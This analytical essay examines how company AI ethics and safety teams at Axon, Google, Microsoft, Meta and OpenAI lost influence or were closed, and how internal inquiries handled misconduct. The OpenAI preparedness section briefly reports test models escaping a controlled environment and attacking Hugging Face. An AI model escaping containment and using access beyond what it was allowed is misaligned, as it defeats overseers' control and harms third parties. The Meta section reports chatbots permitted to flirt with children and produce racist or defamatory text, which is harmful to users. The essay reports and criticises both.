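More than a year before June 2022, Axon first told the board about a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members worried that police would misuse it and use force more often, and that it would do most harm in heavily policed communities. They voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot study, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The Policing Project is a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible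 pilot would need, and they had begun writing a public report.

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Fortune (2022) reported that a concept video showed drones in school ceilings, inside cases that looked like smoke detectors, and that a trained pilot would control the drones remotely after a teacher pressed a panic button. A human operator would make every decision to use force. Government Fleet reported that Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and a full product in 2024.

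| | Pilot the board voted on | Plan Axon announced |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace a police officer's gun in some encounters | Stop mass shootings |
| Location | With police departments | Installed in advance in schools and other public places |
| Surveillance | No constant live surveillance | Live video from cameras around the site |
| Scale | Limited trial | Development of a full product |

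The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance. Its chair, Barry Friedman, knew about the announcement beforehand. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan", he said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith had already published the idea in a 2019 book, where he imagined a Taser drone stopping an attack on a day-care centre. Axon asked its board to review one use of the drone and then announced another, so the board's long review had little bearing on the plan.

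On 6 June nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned. (The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) puts the membership at thirteen.) They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected that Axon had broken its promise to consult them and had rushed ahead while they were urging caution.

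That same day, Axon announced that it was pausing the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith said the drone announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation on this as a potential solution". In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, he acknowledged that Axon's wish to prevent mass shootings "led us to move quickly", and said the delivery date showed what might be possible and was not a launch timetable. He had also argued that a remotely operated drone was far safer than sending an armed person into a volatile situation, and had promised to listen to concerns during several years of development.

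Smith's argument is worth considering, since four board members had supported a pilot of the narrower idea. A company may also reject advice it never promised to follow. But wanting to start a conversation doesn't explain why Axon left out the board, which existed to have that conversation and whose chair was asking for it.

The resignations and the public criticism achieved what the vote had not. Their separate effects are hard to distinguish, and Smith's statement mentioned "considerable public discussion". But members can resign only once, and Axon could then choose different advisers.

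### What Axon has done since the pause

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, and a British branch followed in October. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council considers "a limited number of early stage products per year". The old board had wanted early review, but a company that picks a few products for review can leave out the most controversial ones.

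The council has also been less open than the old board. In September 2023, The Markup could find no public reports from the council or copy of its operating principles on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon has since offered a year-end report for 2023. When The Markup asked whether the council was advising on armed drones, Axon did not answer directly.

Axon did not give up the idea of an armed drone. In April 2023 it wrote that it was exploring robots with "less-lethal" weapons, which it described as an early concept. A foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the project. Axon replied that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings, but did not explain its analysis when The Markup asked. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some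 of which could make a noise as loud as a rifle to distract people. That September, Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale.

By April 2025 Axon was offering Sky-Hero's indoor drone to American police to look inside buildings before officers enter, according to DroneLife (2025). This drone is much less dangerous than the one the board opposed. In October 2026 Axon listed drones and robotics among its products but did not mention the most controversial one, a Taser drone. The company has therefore built up much of the business and technology that an armed drone would need.

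Axon has gone further with face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared people's faces with a list of 6,341 people the police had flagged as potentially dangerous and another 724 with serious warrants. About 50 officers took part, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. The cameras did not alert the officers to matches, which other staff checked later. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch, and said the technology had become much more accurate. Axon had continued laboratory research throughout the pause.

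The 2019 advice was conditional, so a later trial doesn't necessarily go against it. However, the board had wanted face recognition to work equally well for everyone, and Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had also wanted public debate before any community adopted the technology. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment of the privacy risks on 2 December, the day the police and Axon announced the trial. A regulator told about a project that late has little chance to change it, as does an ethics team that hears about a product just before its launch.

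Axon can reply that a small trial in which humans check every match is a sensible way to find out whether the technology is ready. Friedman accepts that a pilot can be a good idea, but wants Axon to publish its accuracy tests and local legislators to debate the technology first.

The technical obstacles of 2019 are also shrinking. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20 per cent more battery life than the last one. Axon didn't list face recognition as a feature, but said the extra power will support future AI tools. As the hardware improves, a decision to keep face recognition off the cameras will depend more on the ethical objections and less on what the cameras can do.

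### Does competition weaken oversight?

Axon's board lost influence when Smith wanted to move quickly. Frimpong argues that competition produces this kind of hurry across the AI industry, and blames it for the loss of authority he calls ethics suppression. Shorter development times leave less time for review. Executives prioritize releasing products, and ethics teams find it harder to delay them. Responsibility may also be divided among so many departments that none can settle a dispute.

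Frimpong compared four companies and found different versions of the problem. At Google, several departments shared responsibility for ethics, which made the work more visible but diluted its authority. At OpenAI, the success of ChatGPT brought investment and rivals, and left fewer opportunities for caution or dissent. Meta's oversight often responded to problems after a release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had formal reviews before the rush to release generative AI, and Frimpong found less sign of internal conflict there. He still counts Microsoft as evidence that a well-developed system is at risk, but a company under pressure doesn't necessarily give in to it.

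Frimpong worked alone, used only public documents, and chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over AI. The study has no comparison group under less pressure, so it can't show that competition caused the loss of influence. A stronger test would use internal records to compare how often the same reviewers delayed products before and after a rival's major release.

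The interview studies offer some more direct support, because they suggest how competition could affect an ethics review through the deadlines and targets that executives set for the people under review. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a product manager said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff".

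Competition explains Axon's behaviour less well. Its closest rival, Motorola Solutions, says that it can add face recognition to body cameras but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to pick people out proactively, though it hasn't ruled out doing so. Axon, the market leader, therefore started its trial while Motorola was holding back. Axon also held back on armed drones, but another company did not. The digital rights group EFF reports that Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, with drones that can crash into an attacker or fire irritants.

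An Axon executive could fairly object that following the ethics board's advice did not keep armed drones out of schools. No company's ethics body can keep them out, because it has no authority over other companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine board members who resigned, wants law as "a backstop" for a different reason. He told The Markup that ethics is subjective and not legally binding, so commercial pressures can easily override it.

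## What happens when the company pays for its ethics team and can close it?

The nine people who resigned from Axon's ethics board each gave up about $15,000 a year in fees. An ethics worker who resigns from a technology company gives up a salary. The company can also dismiss the worker, move the work elsewhere or close the team. If Bietti is right, companies are likely to do these things when a team obstructs profitable plans or when money is short. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have closed, shrunk or moved such teams since 2019, often for disputed reasons.

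### Pressure before anyone loses a job

The leader of a permanent ethics team has to justify its budget every year to executives who also want products to launch. This is difficult because the team's best results are harms that never happened. In an AI company, the team also depends on executives for computing power. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

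Performance reviews put pressure on individual ethics workers. Some companies ask colleagues to assess each other, so an engineer may have a say in the promotion of an ethics worker who delayed the engineer's launch. An ethics worker on a product team may also report to the manager whose product they need to criticise.

Researchers generally need their employer's permission to publish. This rule helps companies protect trade secrets and avoid revealing security flaws, but it also gives them influence over what a paper concludes. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a further review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that a senior manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. Publications also make it easier for researchers to find another job, which leaves them freer to object.

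Staff may also avoid fights they expect to lose. They may do so even if they care only about the public, as an invented example shows. An ethics team expects to prevent $5 million of harm in each of the next four years, or $20 million in all. It then finds a harmful feature that a powerful executive wants to keep. The team thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning the dispute, and that the dispute would add 10 percentage points to the chance that the company closes the team straight away. Objecting does more good than harm only if

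*q* × *H* > *d* × *V*,

where *q* is the chance of winning, *H* is the harm that a win would prevent, *d* is the added chance of closure, and *V* is the harm the team would otherwise prevent in future. The right-hand side is 10 per cent of $20 million, or $2 million. The team therefore does better to keep quiet about any feature that would cause less than $10 million of harm.

Nobody has threatened this team, and its members aren't protecting their salaries. An outsider would see a company that never closes its ethics team and seldom refuses its advice. If the team had a secure budget, so that objecting raised the chance of closure by only 2 percentage points, it would object to any harm above $2 million.

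Real teams don't do this sum, but some of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed held back in the same way.

Staff may also leave by choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher and critic of OpenAI who quit the company in April 2024, said that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work people do) were still there (Fortune, 2024). He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than as a coordinated protest. If the most worried people tend to leave first, a team can become less critical without its managers dismissing anyone.

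### Google, Microsoft and Meta from 2019 to 2023

Google closed its first outside council on AI before it had advised on anything. The company announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google dissolved the council and said that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Google was able to abolish the council only nine days after announcing it, though this can't have been punishment for obstruction, because the council had not yet obstructed anything.

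Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru began with a research paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote it with several co-authors in 2020. It discussed the energy these models use, the prejudices in the text they learn from, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. In December, Google cited a critical email she had sent to an internal group and said it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

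Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said reviewers received the paper a day before its deadline but needed two weeks. He also said it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. Both sides could be right about the rule, since a company can suddenly enforce a neglected rule against a paper it dislikes. Records of how Google treated other late papers, especially flattering ones, would be the best evidence of whether it did this.

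Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her own emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Taking confidential files can be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, even a critic. In May 2021, after losing its two best-known internal critics, Google said it would double its AI ethics research staff to about 200. The size of an ethics team is therefore weak evidence of how freely its members can speak.

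Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. In a leaked recording of a meeting about the change, John Montgomery, a vice president, told staff that top executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly. He also said more of the ethics work would move into product teams. Microsoft closed what was left of the team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 redundancies. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules.

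That November Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to the group building generative AI products. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that these employees would still support that work across the company. Meta later approved rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, but that doesn't show that the old team would have stopped them.

### OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist

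Chloé Bakalar, a political theorist, joined OpenAI as its head of AI ethics in August 2025 and left at the end of July 2026. She was the company's only dedicated ethicist. The Financial Times reported her departure on 10 August. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. She had previously spent six years at Meta, where she set up and led its AI ethics programme.

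OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that no single person or team there is responsible for AI ethics, and that several research teams consider ethics as they build the models. The company had named no replacement when *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) appeared soon after the news.

波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's big companies no longer need ethicists"), blames commercial pressure for Bakalar's exits from both Meta and OpenAI, but offers no evidence of her motives. The commentary also says that Bakalar has returned to academic work, as many scholars do after a year or two in industry.

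Bakalar may have chosen to leave, so OpenAI's decision not to replace her is more informative than her departure. The company's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. One ethicist could not have reviewed everything OpenAI makes, and researchers who think about ethics while they build a model can change it more easily than a philosopher in another office. But if nobody is responsible for ethics, everyone can assume that a colleague has dealt with it, as some of the product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* did. OpenAI could make its explanation more convincing by naming the people on each research team whose written duties include ethics and saying how much time they have for it.

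Research on some of Bakalar's subjects is more likely to continue under this arrangement than research on others. A team that builds chatbots has its own reasons to study how people talk to them, but no team is building machine consciousness as a product, and a research team with a deadline could easily put off studying it for years.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent one. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack.

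An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to a correction in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro left or was removed as head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

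The two accounts agree that different senior people now handle different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters because a model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself could be more dangerous than either test result alone suggests. Someone has to see both results and have the power to act on them. Constantin first wrote that no single team now had a full view of the risks. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain has that view, but it is still unclear whether Jain can stop a release.

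OpenAI explained the reorganisation as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. One person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. Constantin found no sign that anyone on the team had lost a job.

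Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI had already disbanded that team and moved its seven employees to other teams. The team promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later left the company. In July 2026 the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was reportedly leaving as well, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over the role, according to Chen's (2026) *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

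An executive who runs both research and safety can order researchers to fix a problem, which a separate safety chief may be unable to do. But that executive is also responsible for how fast the research goes. Wells Fargo had a similar arrangement, in which the head of the branch division supervised the division's risk officer, and it worked badly.

A list of only the safety departures from OpenAI that summer would be misleading, because senior people who weren't ethics or safety specialists had also left or given up full-time jobs. Brad Lightcap, formerly its chief operating officer, had left, and Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had moved from a full-time job to consulting.

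### Google moves its responsibility team closer to its lobbyists

DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had an AI responsibility team of about 90 people. The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users. In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal email, that the team was being moved to global affairs, which runs Google's lobbying and public policy. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

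Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. They also feared being slower to find dangers in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a brief second-hand account of the Journal's story. Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

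It is easier to check whether the team has access than whether it is independent. Testers need early versions of a model and engineers who will answer their questions. Google could guarantee both whichever department the team is in, and its members will know within a few releases whether Google has done so.

The team was not independent at DeepMind either, since its managers also wanted to release models. In global affairs it has a different conflict of interest. Suppose the testers find that a new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, in the same month that Google's lobbyists are telling legislators that the industry needs no new rules on chemical weapons. A DeepMind manager might want to play down the finding to avoid delaying a launch, and a global affairs manager might want to play it down to avoid undermining the lobbyists. But global affairs may care more than a product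 team about a scandal, and it is under less pressure to meet the launch date.

Google moved such staff in the opposite direction in 2024, when it transferred responsible-AI teams from its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its post *Building for our AI future*. Another team, Responsible Innovation, reviewed projects against Google's AI principles and belonged to the compliance office within global affairs. When the team moved there in 2022, some members worried that its work would shift towards protecting Google, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google split it up, apparently without redundancies. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form.

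Google's stated reason for the 2024 move was closeness to the models, and for the 2026 move it was closeness to other responsibility teams. A company's needs can change in two years, but Google didn't say in its brief explanation what had changed.

On 5 August Google announced changes to DeepMind that extended beyond the responsibility team, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis gave up the title of DeepMind chief executive for what Google called an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence.

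### Punishment, savings or closer integration?

A company might close or move an ethics team to punish it for getting in the way, to save money, or to bring ethics work closer to the products. Each motive would leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Punishment | Cost-cutting | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The team had recently delayed or criticised something executives wanted | The company was cutting costs generally | Product teams were getting ethics advice too late |
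| Who loses a job | Those who objected most | About the same share as in other support departments | Almost nobody |
| The team's budget | Shrinks, or goes to less critical staff | Shrinks | Follows the staff to their new teams |
| A year later | Fewer objections reach executives | The same kind of work, but less of it | Products change earlier, including in ways that cost money |

Punishment explains Gebru's exit better than it explains the other cases. Her exit came days after the dispute over the paper, and both sides agree that the dispute led to it. But they disagree about who ended her employment and whether the paper received an ordinary review. The dispute was also over a critical paper rather than a refusal to approve a product.

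The evidence that OpenAI and Google punished staff in 2026 is weak because it rests mostly on timing. OpenAI reorganised its preparedness team soon after the attack on Hugging Face. It could have been removing a team that had been proved right, or changing who ran safety because its test environment had just failed. Emails or minutes from before the attack would show whether the change was already planned. Google's refusal to let some staff stay in DeepMind could have been a way to control critics or to keep a team of 90 together. If Google let less critical colleagues stay, that would suggest it was trying to control critics.

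Cost-cutting looks most plausible at Microsoft, where the last seven members of the Ethics and Society team lost their jobs in a round of redundancies that covered just under 5 per cent of the workforce. Two months later, Microsoft said that 129 people worked on responsible AI full time. If it had cut nobody else in that group, the seven were also about 5 per cent of it. Whether ethics staff were cut disproportionately therefore depends on whether one counts only the team or everyone who did this work. The second count is fairer, but it leaves out the earlier reorganisation that had already taken more than 20 people from the team.

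Savings explain much less in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $40 billion by August, up more than 66 per cent since the end of 2025, according to CTech. One ethicist's salary would make no visible difference, even though revenue isn't profit and a company that wants to sell shares has a reason to look economical. The preparedness staff apparently kept their jobs, and Google's 90 people were moving to another department there. OpenAI may have wanted staff to focus on fewer things, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked them to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, but that would still be a judgement about how much the ethics work mattered.

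Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all gave integration as a reason, and the interview studies offer some support for it, since early reviews went better than late ones. Google's latest move is harder to explain this way, because it takes testers out of the laboratory that builds the models. The change may bring them closer to the teams that turn the models into products, but the staff who objected thought they would see less.

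Integration can also fail slowly. An ethics worker who joins a product team learns about its plans sooner, but may then depend on the product manager for a good performance review. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers can also lose useful contacts with each reorganisation. Meta broke up its team in 2023, long enough ago to judge the decision by its results. The most useful evidence would be a list of the products that team members changed before and after they moved, with what each change cost Meta. The company's account would look right if they had kept winning expensive changes. If they had won only warning labels after moving, the move would have weakened them, whatever Meta intended.

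The three explanations can also be true at once. A falling budget may explain why a company makes cuts this year, and irritation with the ethics team may explain why it cuts that team. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need a large sample of ethics, legal and marketing teams, with records of which ones had recently blocked or delayed something. If those teams were more likely to be closed, even in years without general redundancies, that would be good evidence of punishment. Press reports of closures would not be enough, because journalists rarely write about an ethics team that delayed a product and kept its budget.

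Bietti's prediction that companies cut ethics teams for obstruction therefore remains largely untested, but her premise that they can do so is not in doubt. If ethics workers elsewhere know only that a team objected and was then closed, the closure can frighten them just as much when it has an innocent explanation.

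## Can an internal ethics body deal with serious misconduct?

An ethics team that fears being shut down can still ask for a warning label or a two-week delay. Accusing the company's own executives of unlawful or gravely harmful conduct takes far more courage, and an ethics team is poorly equipped to prove such an accusation.

### Why misconduct is harder to examine than a product

A product review starts when a manager fills in a form, but no such form alerts the ethics team to misconduct. Misconduct may go on for years before anyone suspects it, the people involved may hide it, and the evidence may be spread across departments that each see only a harmless part. Suppose the company in the call-centre example sells forecasts about named workers to an employer in a country that bans such forecasts. The sales department knows where the customer is, the engineers know which version of the product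 the customer uses, and the lawyers know about the ban. The ethics team reviewed the product two years ago and has no reason to look at it again.

If an engineer tips off the ethics team about misconduct in a sale, the team will need the contract and the sales department's emails. It can ask for them, but the head of sales can refuse, delay or hand over only some of them. The ethics team can't punish someone for destroying documents or lying, as a court can when the lie is under oath, so it can only complain to a more senior manager.

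Company lawyers often take over the investigation of a serious allegation. American courts generally can't make a company disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, a protection known as legal privilege. It usually covers the lawyers' notes and conclusions, but not the underlying facts. Companies would investigate themselves less often if their opponents in court could read every frank report. But the ethics workers who raised the allegation may never learn what the lawyers found, and the company decides how much to publish.

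Escalating a concern may mean taking it to the people responsible for the misconduct. At the fictional company, disputes go to a committee that includes the head of sales, who signed the contract. If the chief executive is responsible, only the board of directors has the authority to act, and an ethics team that reports to an executive may have no way to reach the board. If the ethics body approved the conduct, it also has its own reputation to protect.

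### Meta's rules for chatbots

At Meta, ethics staff reportedly took part in approving rules that the company later disowned. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots.

Meta's rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, according to the Reuters report in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let Meta's assistant write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and invent damaging stories about public figures if it said the stories were untrue.

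According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules, as did its chief ethicist. Reuters did not name the ethicist or report which passages he or she had read. The reviewers may have missed the passages about children because the document was so long, or they may have accepted them, or objected and been overruled. These would be different failures, and only Meta's internal records could show which occurred.

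Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them in early August. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version of the document.

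If Stone is right, Meta had two contradictory sets of rules, and the people training the chatbots had the permissive one. An employee who saw a chatbot flirting with a child could have cited the general policy, but a manager could have answered that the detailed standards allowed it. The employee would then have had to appeal to lawyers and policy staff whose departments had approved those standards. The Reuters report mentions no employee who objected, which is weak evidence that nobody did.

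The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. Reuters added written proof that Meta's rules permitted some of this, and Meta then deleted the passages within about two weeks. The company could therefore correct the rules quickly and easily once it wanted to. *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts that, on the same day as its report on the rules, Reuters also reported the death of a man with a cognitive impairment who was trying to travel to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real person.

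Legislators reacted immediately. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 15 August and demanded documents about Meta's AI policies, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces investigation over AI bots talking to kids inappropriately*. Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* again urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Demands for documents give officials access to records that an ethics team might never see, though they are not findings that a company broke the law.

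California went further in September 2026, when its governor signed Adam's Law. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis procedures and parental controls and to undergo outside child safety audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An outside auditor who found a rule like Meta's could record the problem without first persuading the departments that had approved it.

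### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In early 2025, some Microsoft employees were protesting against the Israeli military's use of the company's technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

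Three months later the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service for mass surveillance. Since 2022 the unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Sources from the unit said the recordings had helped it plan airstrikes and justify arrests.

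According to the Guardian, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in late 2021 and supported a plan to give the unit a separate area within Azure. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data was involved, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (2025). It is therefore disputed whether senior managers tolerated the surveillance or merely failed to ask about it.

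Microsoft opened a second inquiry on 15 August, and it reached a different result.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | Employee protests and earlier press reports | Precise allegations about one military unit |
| Carried out by | Microsoft and an outside firm | The law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants |
| Main evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
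| Finding | No evidence of harm or of broken terms | Evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report |
| Action | None announced | Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud and AI services |

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). He thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because it had promised to protect customers' privacy.

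Privacy explains only part of the first review's failure. The second inquiry did not open the ministry's files either, but it found evidence that Microsoft already had in its own records, including figures for the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. This evidence was much easier to find once reporters had supplied the name of the unit, the type of data and the location of the servers. The first reviewers had to answer a much vaguer question about a very large customer.

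The reviewers may also have received misleading answers. After the Guardian's report, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew during the first review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) states this more firmly, concluding that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not published evidence that would settle the matter. The general manager of its Israeli subsidiary and several other senior staff there have since left, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* reports that headquarters lost trust in the local managers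 and apparently feared that other Israeli bodies were secretly breaking Microsoft's terms.

Some employees in Israel may have had a legal reason to keep quiet. A person with a security clearance from a foreign government can owe that government secrecy about the same work that head office wants to examine. An ethics team in the United States would have had little chance of getting this information just by asking for it. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft is now changing how it oversees employees with these clearances.

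Microsoft gave up some business by disabling the services, but its decision may have done little to stop the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had expected the decision and backed up its data, and the ministry apparently planned to transfer the data to a competitor. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), issued with other rights groups, welcomed the decision and pressed Microsoft to avoid contributing to further abuses.

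Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the inquiry's factual findings. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, gives them in a few paragraphs and describes both internal investigations as "attorney-directed". The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that nobody examined the military's data and that the summary leaves out the staff departures. The summary also doesn't explain why the first review missed the evidence, although that would be the most useful finding for anyone designing a better internal inquiry.

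The summary mentions lawyers and the human rights team, but describes no role for Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI or its Sensitive Uses team. They may have helped without credit, but a team that reviews AI products before release would not normally learn what a customer keeps in rented storage.

Microsoft has since promised to make stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and to repeat them when circumstances change. It has also opened an anonymous channel for any employee to report technology practices that may violate company policy. That channel might have helped an engineer who knew about the phone recordings, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance. A similar channel would have been less useful at Meta, where a written policy allowed the conduct.

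### Routes around the ethics body

The board of directors has more power than anyone else in a company. It can dismiss the chief executive, hire its own lawyers and order managers to cooperate. But directors meet only a few times a year and depend heavily on what managers tell them, as Wells Fargo's directors found. Meta's directors also have limited independence, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair, and controls most of the shareholders' votes.

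Employees can put pressure on executives by organising, as Microsoft's did through No Azure for Apartheid, a group that disrupted company events. Microsoft has dismissed five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. IHRB argues that Microsoft acted because of journalism and the legal review that followed, not because of internal criticism. This is right about the second inquiry but probably undervalues the protests, since Microsoft cited employees' concerns when it announced the result of the first. The protesters persuaded the company to investigate but couldn't tell it where to look. They also wanted far more than Microsoft gave them, and in August 2026 organisers were still demanding that it cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers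 say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

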